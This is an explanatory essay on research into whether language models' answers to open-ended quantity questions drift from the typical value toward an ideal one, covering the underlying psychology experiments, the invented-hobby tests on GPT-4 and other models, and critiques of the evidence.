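# Do language models answer with what is typical or what is ideal? The descriptive and prescriptive theory of response sampling

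## The theory and the human experiments behind it

Many questions people ask a language model have no single right answer. If someone asks how many hours of television a person watches in a day, one, two, three and five are all reasonable answers, but the model has to choose a single answer. Choosing one answer from the many possible is called *response sampling*. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this choice has a descriptive component, which comes from what is common or average, and a prescriptive component, which comes from what the model treats as good or ideal.

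*Exploring Value Biases* (2024), the first version of the work, uses television viewing as an example. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, put the average at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2. When asked separately for the first number that came to mind, it answered 2.5, which is closer to the ideal than to the average, even though that question did not ask for a healthy amount.

That first version came out in February 2024, called the effect "value bias" and tested it on forty everyday quantities. A short version, *LLM Sample* (2024), appeared at a workshop on language models and cognition at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and added a case about how long patients take to recover. The full paper, which expanded the forty quantities to 500 concepts, followed in July 2025 at the Vienna meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). According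 to the project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), ACL selected the paper for an oral presentation and a panel.

### From probabilities to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to each score and divides by the total. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the draw, because the program divides every score by T first:

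$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, "3" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.2. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked their questions about everyday quantities at a temperature of 0.8, which would change those probabilities to roughly 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the answer is "2".

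Lowering the temperature therefore moves answers toward the most likely value, which need not be the average. In the example, the average is 2.7 and the answer at temperature zero is 2. A model can miss the average this way without any notion of what is good, so a miss alone is weak evidence for the theory. To support the theory, answers must differ from the average in the direction of the ideal, and for reasons other than the shape of the distribution.

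Developers make a *base model* by training a network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They usually then train it further to follow requests, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. RLHF is an obvious way that ideals could influence a model's answers, and a base model has not yet undergone it.

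### What people call typical, and what comes to mind

The idea of combining a descriptive and a prescriptive part comes from psychology, where it began as a finding about categories. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, asked what makes one member of a category a better example than another. He compared common categories, such as birds, with categories that serve a goal. In both kinds, members tended to be more typical when they were closer to an ideal and when people thought they encountered them more often as members of the category. Resemblance to the category's average member predicted typicality only in common categories.

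An ideal can differ from what is frequent. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, but hardly any diet food has zero calories, according to *Ad Hoc Categories* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In a second experiment, Barsalou showed that ideals and average resemblance both cause typicality, and that context can change which of them determines it.

Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, argued that people mix what is typical and what is ideal within a single judgement. They split 92 people into three groups and asked each group for either the average, the ideal or the "normal" amount of 20 quantities. People thought that the average person watched about four hours of television a day and that about three was normal. The normal amount was on the ideal side of the average for 15 of the 20 quantities. For 14 it fell between the average and the ideal, compared with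 the third or so expected by chance. Further studies found the same mixture in words like "large", in judgements of how typical an example is, and in a category the participants had only just learned.

Calling something normal is still a considered judgement. The question of which options occur to a person in the first place lies closer to response sampling, and Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed the research on it. They concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable, and that the probable purpose is to make decisions manageable. A person with a free afternoon gains little by considering a trip to the moon, which almost nobody takes, or a bank robbery, which is a bad idea. (Those two examples are from Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*)

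Bear and colleagues tested the idea on 40 everyday quantities. One hundred people gave either averages or ideals, and another hundred typed the first number that came to mind during a five-second countdown. For television, the mean answers were 3.38 hours for the average, 1.63 for the ideal and 2.87 for the first number. The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 29 of the 40 quantities (p = 0.006), and for 26 of those it fell between the average and the ideal. A regression predicting the first number, using the logarithms of the answers, gave the average a weight of 0.77 and the ideal a weight of 0.18.

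The wording of the sampling question is suspect because it can easily be read as asking for a recommendation. People in the sampling group saw "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day", which is the ideal question without the word "ideal". The 2024 question to GPT-4 used the same phrase, while the 2025 paper uses "a person watches" instead.

Later work by Tracey Mills, reported in Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), suggests that for people, too, what comes to mind depends on more than how likely and how valued it is.

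### Measuring the drift

Sivaprasad and colleagues measure the same effect in models with three numbers for each concept C: the reported average A(C), the reported ideal I(C), and the sample S(C), which is the single value the model gives when the question mentions neither. *Drift*, written α, is the distance from average to sample, with a plus sign if it runs toward the ideal. *Normalised drift*, α̂, divides that by the distance between average and ideal:

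$$\alpha = (A - S)\times\mathrm{sign}(A - I), \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\alpha}{|A - I|}$$

For the human television figures, α is 3.38 − 2.87 = 0.51 hours. The gap between average and ideal is 1.75 hours, so α̂ is 0.29, meaning that the first number that came to mind was 29% of the way from the average to the ideal. A value above 1 means that the sample is beyond the ideal. This happened in the human data for weekly hours of exercise, where the average was 4.00, the ideal 5.58 and the sample 6.33, giving an α̂ of about 1.5.

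Normalised drift can be misleadingly large when the average and the ideal nearly coincide, because it is divided by the difference between them. People put the average number of romantic partners in a lifetime at 6.09 and the ideal at 5.77, but the first number that came to mind was 8.06. This is about two partners above the average, while the ideal is only 0.32 below it, so α̂ is −6.2. Counting how many concepts have a positive α avoids this problem but ignores the size of the drift.

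### The flubbing experiment

A few heavy users raise the average for everyday quantities like text messages or sugary drinks, so most people fall below it. For many of these quantities, less is also better, so someone who merely named a common amount would land on the ideal side of the average even if values had no influence on the answer. Bear and colleagues ruled out this explanation by inventing a hobby, "flubbing", and setting both how common and how good different amounts of it were.

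Each participant read either that flubbing was healthy or that it was unhealthy, and then saw, one page at a time, how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week. Each amount appeared beside a health grade from A+ to D−. Participants were then asked, without forewarning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. Afterwards they estimated the average.

The 2018 study had 400 participants. The journal version, which the same group and Fiery Cushman published in *Cognition* in 2020, had 1,200, in a pre-registered design whose results Sivaprasad and colleagues set out in an appendix. It crossed two distributions with three ideals. The amounts formed either a single bell curve (mean 45 minutes, standard deviation 15) or two narrow humps around 35 and 75 (standard deviation 5 each). The best grade went to low amounts, to high amounts or to 50 minutes. The test in each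 case was whether people's first numbers differed from their own estimates of the average:

| Ideal | Best grade | First number against estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 20 minutes | t(331) = 11.98, p < 0.001 |
| High | over 80 minutes | t(293) = 16.55, p < 0.001 |
| Intermediate | 50 minutes | t(318) = 0.085, p = 0.93 |

A t-value is the mean difference divided by its standard error, so values of 12 and 16.5 are very large. The numbers in brackets imply that the 1,200 people gave 945 usable pairs of answers.

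The null result in the last row is a slightly imperfect control. The ideal of 50 was close to the mean in both conditions, so answers had little room to shift toward it, but the mean was 45 in the one-hump condition and 55 in the two-hump condition. A pull toward 50 would raise answers in the first and lower them in the second, so a test that pools the two could miss both effects.

The 2018 study is the better guide to the size of the effect in minutes. First numbers averaged 33.78 under the low ideal and 60.47 under the high one. Estimates of the average were 40.77 and 49.48, although the true average over the two distributions was about 50 in both cases. Under the low ideal, even the estimate of the average was about nine minutes off in the direction of the ideal. Because α measures drift from the reported average, it can understate the ideal's pull.

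To check whether any label beside the numbers would have had the same effect, Bear and colleagues tested 101 more people, half of whom saw the altitude at which each person flubbed instead of a verdict on health. The mean first number was 34.59 with health labels and 41.16 with altitudes (p = 0.038). The health labels had a larger effect than the altitudes, but the sample was small and the statistical margin modest.

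### Frequency times value

The psychologists also used flubbing to test how the two components combine. If people add them, a superb amount that nobody flubs should still come to mind fairly often, but if people multiply them, it should almost never come to mind, because its frequency of zero makes the product zero. In 2018 the product fitted far better than the weighted sum, even though the sum had two more adjustable parameters, and a model with frequency alone fitted worst.

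The 2020 study compared further versions, and the best was a product in which value enters through an exponential. With f(x) for the frequency of an option and v(x) for its value:

$$P(x) \propto f(x)\,e^{v(x)}$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we rescale the products to add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every v(x) doesn't change the resulting probabilities, so only differences in value matter.

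For example, three options of 30, 45 and 60 minutes might have frequencies of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 and values of −1, 0 and 1. The exponentials of the values are 0.37, 1 and 2.72. Multiplying these by the frequencies gives 0.092, 0.5 and 0.680, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.072, 0.393 and 0.534. The mean rises from 45 to about 51.9 minutes, and 60 minutes becomes the most likely choice even though 45 minutes is twice as common.

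For a bell curve the result is tidier. Let the frequencies have mean μ and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and let value rise in a straight line, v(x) = kx. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{kx} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\mu-k\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This is the same bell curve, with the same spread, shifted by k times the variance. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the drift, and there is no drift if everybody does the same thing, however strong the ideal. In the health-label condition above, the standard deviation was 15 and the mean first number was about 10.4 minutes below 45. A linear value with a slope of −0.046 per minute would produce this drift, making an option about 1.6 times less likely for every ten minutes added.

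If value is linear in x, it has no maximum, so a steep enough slope moves the mean past any ideal a person might name. If value peaks at an ideal I and falls off on both sides as −(x − I)²/2τ², where a larger τ means a slower fall, the mean always lies between μ and I. Normalised drift is then σ²/(σ² + τ²). The drift of 0.29 for television would correspond to a τ about 1.6 times the spread of viewing habits.

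### A theory about behaviour

Applied to language models, the theory describes which answers they give. Sivaprasad and colleagues use Daniel Kahneman's term System-1, which refers to fast and automatic judgement, for answers that a model gives without step-by-step reasoning. They write that they do not mean to humanise the models, and they leave the study of internal representations to later work. The theory would fit a network that stored an ideal for every concept, but it would also fit one that stored no ideals and had only learned skewed word frequencies. On their project page, they go further and call the bias "a first-order property of autoregressive sampling", meaning the token-by-token generation described above, which experiments on outputs alone cannot establish.

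The authors find the result surprising because the usual explanation for people doesn't obviously apply to a model. People pursue goals, and thinking of good options first helps them. The authors write in the 2024 version that next-token prediction "is not goal-driven", so it is unclear why value should affect which number a model produces.

Language models may lean toward ideals because they learned from text that people wrote. If the first things that come to people's minds depend on how common they are multiplied by how good they are, human writing probably follows the same pattern, and it also contains a great deal of advice. A program that imitated this text perfectly would shift its answers toward human ideals even if it had no goals of its own. It could still report the average correctly when asked, because text about averages tends to quote statistics. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* partly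 allows for this explanation, since it describes the ideals as imported from training data. The 2025 paper leaves open how much comes from the text and how much from RLHF.

This reply makes the drift much less surprising, but anyone who treats a model's answers as neutral samples from the real world will still get skewed samples, whatever the cause. The reply explains the drift less well when nobody has ever written about the quantity. GPT-4's picks also moved toward the better grades for an invented hobby, where the model had no old statistics or advice columns to imitate.

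## Experiments with an invented hobby

An invented hobby is also the cleanest test of the theory in models, because nobody knows exactly which figures about television or sugary drinks were in a model's training data. Sivaprasad and colleagues adapted the flubbing experiment for GPT-4, renamed the hobby "glubbing" and drew the amounts from a symmetric bell curve. The most common value, the middle value and the average are equal in such a curve, so a model that answered with any of them would give the same number.

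The researchers first checked that GPT-4 had no expectations about the hobby's made-up name. Given no data, the model estimated that people spent an average of zero hours a week on the hobby and graded it C+, near the middle of the scale.

Each prompt in the main experiment then listed the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. Each number had a grade from A+ to D− beside it. More hours earned a better grade under the high ideal, fewer hours earned a better grade under the low ideal, and values near the middle earned the best grades in the control. The prompt ended by asking the model to "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours", as a whole number from 0 to 100. In separate runs, the prompt asked for the average instead. Each condition was run 100 times.

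GPT-4's samples averaged 46.72 under the high ideal, 36.50 under the low ideal and 44.95 in the control, while its reported averages stayed near 45 in all three conditions. It could evidently read the list correctly, but its samples moved toward the better grades. The 2024 version of the paper gives the same means for the high and low ideals to one decimal place, with p = 0.003 for the high ideal and p < 0.001 for the low one.

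The drift disappeared when the grades carried no information. Samples did not differ significantly from reported averages when the researchers left the grades out (p = 0.52) or assigned them at random. It persisted when they replaced the single bell curve with two narrow peaks at 35 and 65 hours. (Two equal peaks there would average 50, so keeping the average at 45 would take twice as many people in the lower peak.)

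### A lopsided pull

The two shifts are very unequal. Measured from 45, samples rose by 1.72 hours under the high ideal and fell by 8.50 under the low one, nearly five times as much. If value changes in a straight line with slope k, the bell curve shifts by k times the variance, which is 15² = 225 here:

$$k_{\text{high}} = \frac{1.72}{225} \approx 0.0076, \qquad k_{\text{low}} = -\frac{8.50}{225} \approx -0.038$$

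The exponential of ten times each slope gives the effect of a ten-hour difference. Under the high ideal, ten extra hours made an answer about 8% more likely than its frequency alone would. Under the low ideal, ten fewer hours made it about 46% more likely. The theory does not explain why the effect was larger under the low ideal, since near the mean the grade changed by one step every five hours in both conditions.

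The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. In the main text, Sivaprasad and colleagues present the grades as the only thing that changed, but the health advice in their printed prompts also differs. In the high-ideal prompt, doctors tell patients to glub as much as possible. In the low-ideal prompt, they call glubbing safe "for a few minutes every week" and warn of serious health risks beyond that. The warning is stronger than a recommendation, and it suggests a specific amount far below 45 hours. The control prompt has no health advice.

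The grades were also asymmetric at the top of the scale. In the printed high-ideal list, only two of the 100 people have an A+, at 80 and 82 hours. In the low-ideal list, eleven people do, all at 23 hours or fewer, so GPT-4 was given many more examples of a perfect score with that list.

These differences can't be the full explanation, because the imbalance reversed when Sivaprasad and colleagues used larger numbers. With means from 145 to 445, the upward pull was stronger. A single slope therefore doesn't describe well how much grades affect GPT-4's answers, even within this task.

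The health advice also raises the question of whether the grades matter at all. According to the 2024 version, a control with random grades produced no significant shift "in the positive or the negative case", which seems to mean that the advice stayed in place while the grades were scrambled. If so, the advice alone was not enough to move GPT-4's answers. Either way, both the advice and the grades tell the model what is good, so failing to separate them weakens the estimate of the pull's size more than the claim that a pull exists.

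### Other models

Sivaprasad and colleagues repeated the experiment with five more models and with GPT-4 at temperature zero. Llama is made by Meta, and Mistral and Mixtral by Mistral AI. The reported averages were between 44.5 and 45.3 in every case. The table gives the mean sample, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Low ideal | Control | High ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 36.80 (18.23) | 44.46 (18.38) | 46.13 (24.58) |
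| Llama-3-70b | 35.40 (17.21) | 44.48 (16.33) | 46.68 (4.58) |
| Mistral-7b | 46.08 (5.39) | 44.24 (5.57) | 54.00 (4.83) |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 46.86 (6.08) | 43.77 (8.08) | 54.17 (4.88) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.31 (4.08) | 44.92 (6.08) | 46.58 (4.68) |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | 36.00 (2.02) | 44.36 (2.03) | 46.58 (2.01) |

The paper marks ten of the twelve results under a high or low ideal as significant, but only nine of those support the theory. The exception is Mixtral, whose samples under the low ideal rose significantly (p = 0.0007), away from the better grades. Mistral's samples under the low ideal also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.054). The other non-significant result is Llama-2's under the high ideal. None of the control results is significant.

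Mistral and Mixtral also show the opposite imbalance to GPT-4. Their answers rose by about nine hours under the high ideal and didn't fall at all under the low one. Still, every model gave higher numbers when high was good than when low was good, by between 7.3 hours (Mixtral) and 11.3 hours (Llama-3). What counts as good clearly affects all of them, but it doesn't always move the answer from the average toward the ideal, as the theory claims it should. Something else in the low-ideal prompt seems to raise the answers of the two Mistral AI models.

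### Rewording, debiasing and a critic

A model asked for a number "to represent" a hobby might choose a good example rather than a random one. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried ten wordings, and in all of them the samples drifted toward the better grades, by an average of about 3.1 hours downward and 2.1 upward. In one wording, they asked for the hours of "a person" and told the model to make sure that the sample followed the distribution. The model still produced 42.86 under the low ideal and 47.83 under the high one, so the word "represent" does not cause the whole effect.

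The size of the drift is much less certain than its direction. Under the low ideal, "Give one representative number" gave 43.33 and "Give a representative number" gave 39.12. These requests mean practically the same thing, but their results differ by more than most of the drifts in the test. None of the ten wordings came close to the headline figure of 36.50. It is also unclear which question produced that figure, because the 2024 version reports the same means but shows a prompt asking for the first number that comes to mind. That question gave 40.33 in the test of wordings.

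The drift also appeared with other descriptions and names for the hobby. Sivaprasad and colleagues described glubbing as good or bad for fitness, mental well-being, social skills, creativity or sleep. As expected, samples rose by 1 to 3 hours with the positive descriptions and fell by 2 to 7 hours with the negative ones. All five negative descriptions kept the phrase about serious health risks, so they vary the reason for the low ideal less than they appear to. The rows for social skills and creativity have identical means and standard deviations but different p-values, which suggests a copying error. Ten other nonsense names, such as "blorfing" and "snoffling", gave similar results.

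Telling the model to avoid the drift did not reduce it. The researchers took one of the ten wordings and added "Make sure not to sample higher than likely samples" under the high ideal. The drift was 2.46 hours with this instruction and 2.34 without it. Under the low ideal, the drift was 4.33 hours with the matching instruction not to sample lower and 1.81 without it. This larger increase may not be real, given how much small changes of wording matter.

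A more direct instruction may work better. *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, a small set of exploratory experiments on a personal website, tested GPT-4o mini on invented activities in May 2026. With a list of twelve values and an instruction to rely only on the distribution and ignore the desirability grades, normalised drift was −0.007, which is close to zero. This instruction names the grades, whereas the one about "likely samples" leaves the model to work out what is distorting its answer. The comparison is only suggestive because the model, the list and the question all differed from the original.

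Sivaprasad and colleagues also tried using a model as a critic to score the samples. A critic that scored only by the distribution should give its highest scores to numbers near 45. Since samples under the low ideal were mostly too low, the scores should have risen with the number. Instead they fell, with a correlation of −0.65, so the critic tended to favour samples that had drifted further. Under the high ideal the correlation was 0.22, again in favour of the better grades, and a critic meant to be unbiased did worse, at 0.447. A second model call is often used to catch errors in the first, but it can't catch errors that both calls share. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* acknowledges that designing an unbiased critic is "non-trivial".

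### A moved centre and a lost spread

The control results show that the samples had the right centre when no direction was better, but not that the models were drawing from the list. Sivaprasad and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which pools two sets of numbers, ranks them and checks whether one set tends to rank higher, so it mainly detects a shift in location. The standard deviation was 18.38 for Llama-2's control samples and 1.30 for its reported averages, but the test found no significant difference between the two sets (p = 0.12).

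A model that drew faithfully from the list would produce samples with a standard deviation of about 15. Temperature reduces this slightly. Dividing every score by T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, and for a shifted bell curve this gives

$$\left(e^{-(x-\mu-k\sigma^2)^2/2\sigma^2}\right)^{1/T} = e^{-(x-\mu-k\sigma^2)^2/2T\sigma^2}$$

The variance is T times as large, and the centre is unchanged. At 0.8, the temperature used for everyday quantities, the standard deviation would be 15 × √0.8, or about 13.4. At temperature zero, only the peak would remain. If the theory's formula is right, temperature should change the spread but not the drift. GPT-4's means at temperature zero are indeed within about half an hour of its headline means, although the low ideal is 42 instead of 36 in the 2024 version.

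GPT-4's tiny spread in the table is expected, because its temperature was zero. The standard deviations of 4 to 8 for GPT-3.5, Mistral and Mixtral are harder to explain if these models were sampling from the list. Llama-3 had about the right spread in two conditions but lost most of it under the high ideal.

Later research found this loss of spread in tasks where no option is better than another. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls, and B in all 200 when they swapped the percentages. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

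The cause is the model's probabilities, not the random draw. At temperature zero, the scores of A and B differed by 14.75. A 70/30 split requires a difference equal to the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85. Shrinking the difference that far would take a temperature of around 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Yet GPT-4o could describe the distributions well. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Across five tasks, the mean error was 0.52 for single answers and 0.03 when the model listed 20 draws or stated the probabilities. Putting 20 examples in the prompt barely reduced the error for single answers, to 0.50, so the 100 examples in a glubbing prompt do not guarantee faithful sampling.

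Examples had looked more promising in earlier work. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) found that up to ten examples usually reduced the error of Meta's early LLaMA models, and that instruction tuning increased it. Jang and colleagues confirmed the effect of instruction tuning in three newer model families, but even the base models were not reliable samplers.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Sample What You Say* that the best method without further training removed only 19% of the error. They then trained a small model by having it answer the same question many times and rewarding the answers that came up too rarely. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%.

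The coin example shows that bad sampling can also move the centre, with no ideal involved. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's samples for weighted coins were also consistently biased toward ones. The centre moved in the 70/30 task too, where the share of A went from 70% to 100%. Bad sampling is therefore a serious rival explanation for drift in everyday quantities, many of which have lopsided distributions.

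A tendency to repeat the most likely answer is a much weaker rival explanation for the glubbing results. A model that always gave the peak of the symmetric curve would answer 45 whichever way the grades ran, and a fixed favourite number would not change with the grades either. This tendency explains why the answers vary so little, but it is compatible with the theory's account of why they move. Weighting a bell curve by a linear value shifts its peak exactly as far as its mean, so a model could let the grades shift the curve and then answer near the new peak every time. Anyone who used such answers to simulate a population would get the wrong average and too little variety.

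Training may also push answers toward both the typical and the ideal. Human raters prefer familiar, typical answers, according to an analysis reported in The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, and models trained on their ratings become more repetitive. That preference would favour the most common value rather than the ideal one, so it could explain the lost spread but not the drift toward good grades.

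The article's remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. An ordinary program can then draw one of them at random. On 100 opinion-survey questions, Jang and colleagues found that stated distributions had an error of 0.22 against real responses, compared with 0.46 for answers collected from simulated respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tasks, shows the same advantage for most general-purpose models, but models trained specifically on human behaviour tend to do better when sampled.

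These comparisons measure spread and overall accuracy, so they don't show whether a stated distribution would also avoid the pull toward the ideal. One could test this by giving a model the graded glubbing list and asking it to write out the probabilities. The model's reported averages stayed near 45 under both ideals, which is some reason to expect a smaller drift.

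## Questions about real quantities, and the comparison with people

In the hobby experiments, the prompt told the model which amounts were good. To test whether models also lean toward ideals the prompt doesn't state, Sivaprasad and colleagues tested them on 500 real concepts from ten domains, including health, education, personal finance and international politics. Examples are the number of sugary drinks a person has in a week and the number of trees a person plants in a year.

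For each concept, the researchers asked for the average, the ideal and a sample in separate conversations. They ran each question ten times, which gave 15,000 answers per model. They then counted the concepts for which the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. If ideals had no influence and nothing else favoured one side, about half of the samples would fall there. A binomial test gives the probability, in that case, of a count at least as high as the observed one.

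GPT-4 gave usable answers for 444 concepts, and 304 of its samples (68%) fell on the ideal side. Chance would give about 222, with a standard deviation of √(444 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 10.5, so the result is almost eight standard deviations above chance. Luck is not a plausible explanation, although this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the test treats the concepts as independent and some are near-duplicates (community clean-up events appear under two domains).

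The appendix listing the concepts doesn't quite match this description. It has about 280 concepts under eleven headings, the eleventh being pet care. Eighteen of the concepts are already averages, such as the "average number of apps installed on a smartphone". A sampling question built from one of these would also ask for the average, which would tend to hide drift.

### Base models, tuned models and size

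The share of samples on the ideal side varies a lot between models. Among the Llama models, it ranges from 0.539 for Llama-2-7b, a small base model, to 0.777 for Llama-3-70b-Instruct, which is ten times larger and which Meta also trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 is in between, at 0.680. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* reports that, across 15 models, the pull toward the ideal grows with both size and instruction tuning.

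If models drifted toward the ideal only because they imitate human writing, a base model should drift about as often as people do. People's first numbers fell on the ideal side for 29 of 40 quantities, or 0.725. Llama-2-7b's figure is far lower, at 0.539, which would be only about 1.7 standard errors above chance even if all 500 of its answers were usable. So pretraining on its own may contribute little, although a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may also just be bad at answering questions about averages. The lowest- and highest-scoring models differ in size, tuning and generation, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of the three.

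A bigger problem is that the share records only whether answers fall on the ideal side, not how far they drift. Suppose two models both drift one unit toward the ideal on every concept, but their answers have random error with a standard deviation of 10 units for the first and 1.3 for the second. The first would land on the ideal side about 54% of the time and the second about 78%. Those two figures span nearly the whole range among the Llama models. Larger and better-tuned models tend to answer more consistently, so their higher shares could reflect less noise around the same drift. Comparing the size of the drift across models would show whether these models drift further or only answer more consistently.

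There is, however, a good theoretical reason to expect tuning to add a pull. RLHF usually maximises the average reward r(x) that answers earn, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities π₀(x). The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point to a known result about the best solution:

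$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the psychologists' formula for what comes to mind, f(x)e^{v(x)}. The base model's probability takes the place of frequency, and the reward divided by β takes the place of value. So if raters reward answers that describe healthy or decent behaviour, RLHF will add the kind of prescriptive component the theory describes. If human writing already contains such a component, the exponents add, and the tuned model shifts further toward the ideal than the text it learned from.

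If raters instead prefer typical answers, as in the analysis that The Decoder reported, the result is different. Suppose the reward rises with how likely the base model finds an answer, so that r(x) = c ln π₀(x). Putting this into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

which is the base model at a lower temperature, 1/(1 + c/β), with no ideal added.

Research on the range of answers mostly fits this second possibility. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, where one model in each pair had more training on human or AI preferences. They used the models to simulate groups of people, who chose colours for 199 words and judged which animals or politicians were most alike. Preference training generally made the simulated people more similar to each other, with some exceptions among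 Google's Gemma models. In the colour task, no model produced simulated people who differed nearly as much as real people do.

*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) found a similar loss of variety when it compared people's word associations with one model's. People's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the model's. For 22 of 23 concepts, the model's answers were also more similar to a given person's, on average, than people's answers were to one another's. One would expect this if the model's answers were close to the human average. The paper suggests RLHF as a plausible cause, but a study of one model can't show what tuning changed.

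Shapira and colleagues did find a shift toward norms. They compared how well the base and tuned models in 120 pairs predicted 10,050 decisions people made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In bargaining, its lead in correlation grew with model size, from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more. Tuned models seem to predict more reasonable behavior than people show over repeated rounds, where real players bluff and retaliate.

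The result reversed when the players had no history with each other. Tuned models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Their predictions for one-shot games were also closer to Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This rules out general damage from tuning, which would have made the models worse everywhere. But the norm here is game theory's idea of a rational choice, which is quite different from a norm like a healthy amount of television. A single question about a quantity is also closer to the one-shot tasks, where tuned models described people better.

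*A Theory of LLM Sampling* lists the origin of the ideals as an open question, with the possible sources separated "only coarsely so far". That seems right. Tuning probably matters, but it could be raising the share either by teaching models what is good or by making them repeat what is common.

### Typical values below the average

Repeating what is common can look like a preference for the ideal when a few heavy users raise the average, which is why the psychologists invented flubbing. Suppose ten people have 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 10 and 22 sugary drinks a week. The average is 5, but the most common number is 2, and eight of the ten drink less than the average. A model that gave the most common number would answer below the average, and a model that picked one of the ten people at random usually would too, so both answers would count as drift toward the ideal.

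*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that the most common value can be far from the mean when a distribution has a long tail. The objection also applies to the effect of tuning. A base model whose answers vary widely will sometimes give 10 or 22, so its ten answers will average closer to 5, while a tuned model that gives 2 every time will always be on the ideal side.

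Quantities where more is better provide a test of this. A long tail of high values puts the typical value below the average, farther from the ideal, so the tail can't explain a sample that rises above the average toward a high ideal.

People pass this test, but the evidence is far from decisive. Of the 40 quantities in the human study, seven had an ideal above the average: exercise, fruit and vegetables, books, calls to parents, sleep, walking and car washes. People's first numbers were above the average for six of these and just below it for fruit and vegetables. At least six out of seven would be above the average by chance about 6% of the time.

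GPT-4's sample usually moved toward the ideal when the ideal was below the reported average, but not when it was above. Sivaprasad and colleagues published its answers for 36 of the same 40 quantities. The sample fell for 22 of the 30 with an ideal below the average, and rose for only two of the six with an ideal above it, coffee and laundry. This is roughly what we would expect from the objection, although the table has a more basic fault.

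The 500-concept test includes many quantities where more is better, such as trees planted, income saved and waste composted. A separate count for these would be much stronger evidence than the total of 304, which combines them with the other quantities. Without that count, the hobby experiments are the better evidence for a pull toward the ideal, because they gave GPT-4 symmetric lists to draw on.

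### The 36 quantities

Sivaprasad and colleagues use the 36 quantities to compare GPT-4 with people. They report that 24 of its samples were on the ideal side (p = 0.033) and that its normalised drift did not correlate with people's (r = −0.02). They conclude that the model has a strong value bias but that its value system doesn't match the human one. These are some of GPT-4's answers, averaged over ten runs:

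| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Phone checks in a day | 79.35 | 22.24 | 3.6 |
| % of students cheating on an exam | 67.3 | 0 | 3.35 |
| Nightly sleep (hours) | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Cups of coffee in a day | 1.85 | 2.8 | 2.52 |
| Car washes in a year | 12.02 | 12.0 | 3.34 |

The sample for daily calories is 3.7, which is neither a typical nor an ideal amount. In the full table, 32 of the 36 samples are between 2 and 6, although the reported averages range from about 0.5 computer crashes a week to 2,400 calories a day. At temperature zero, GPT-4 answered exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 quantities.

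The model seems to have defaulted to a particular small number regardless of the question, much as GPT-4o tended to answer 42 when Jang and colleagues asked for a random number up to 100. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for the first number that came to mind and saying that there was no correct answer.

A program that answered 3 every time would land on the ideal side for 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did, and this result would be highly significant under the binomial test (p = 0.006). For 34 of the 36 quantities, GPT-4's sample fell on the same side of its reported average as the number 3. These include the two apparent successes with high ideals, coffee and laundry, which were the only ones of those six with an average below 3.

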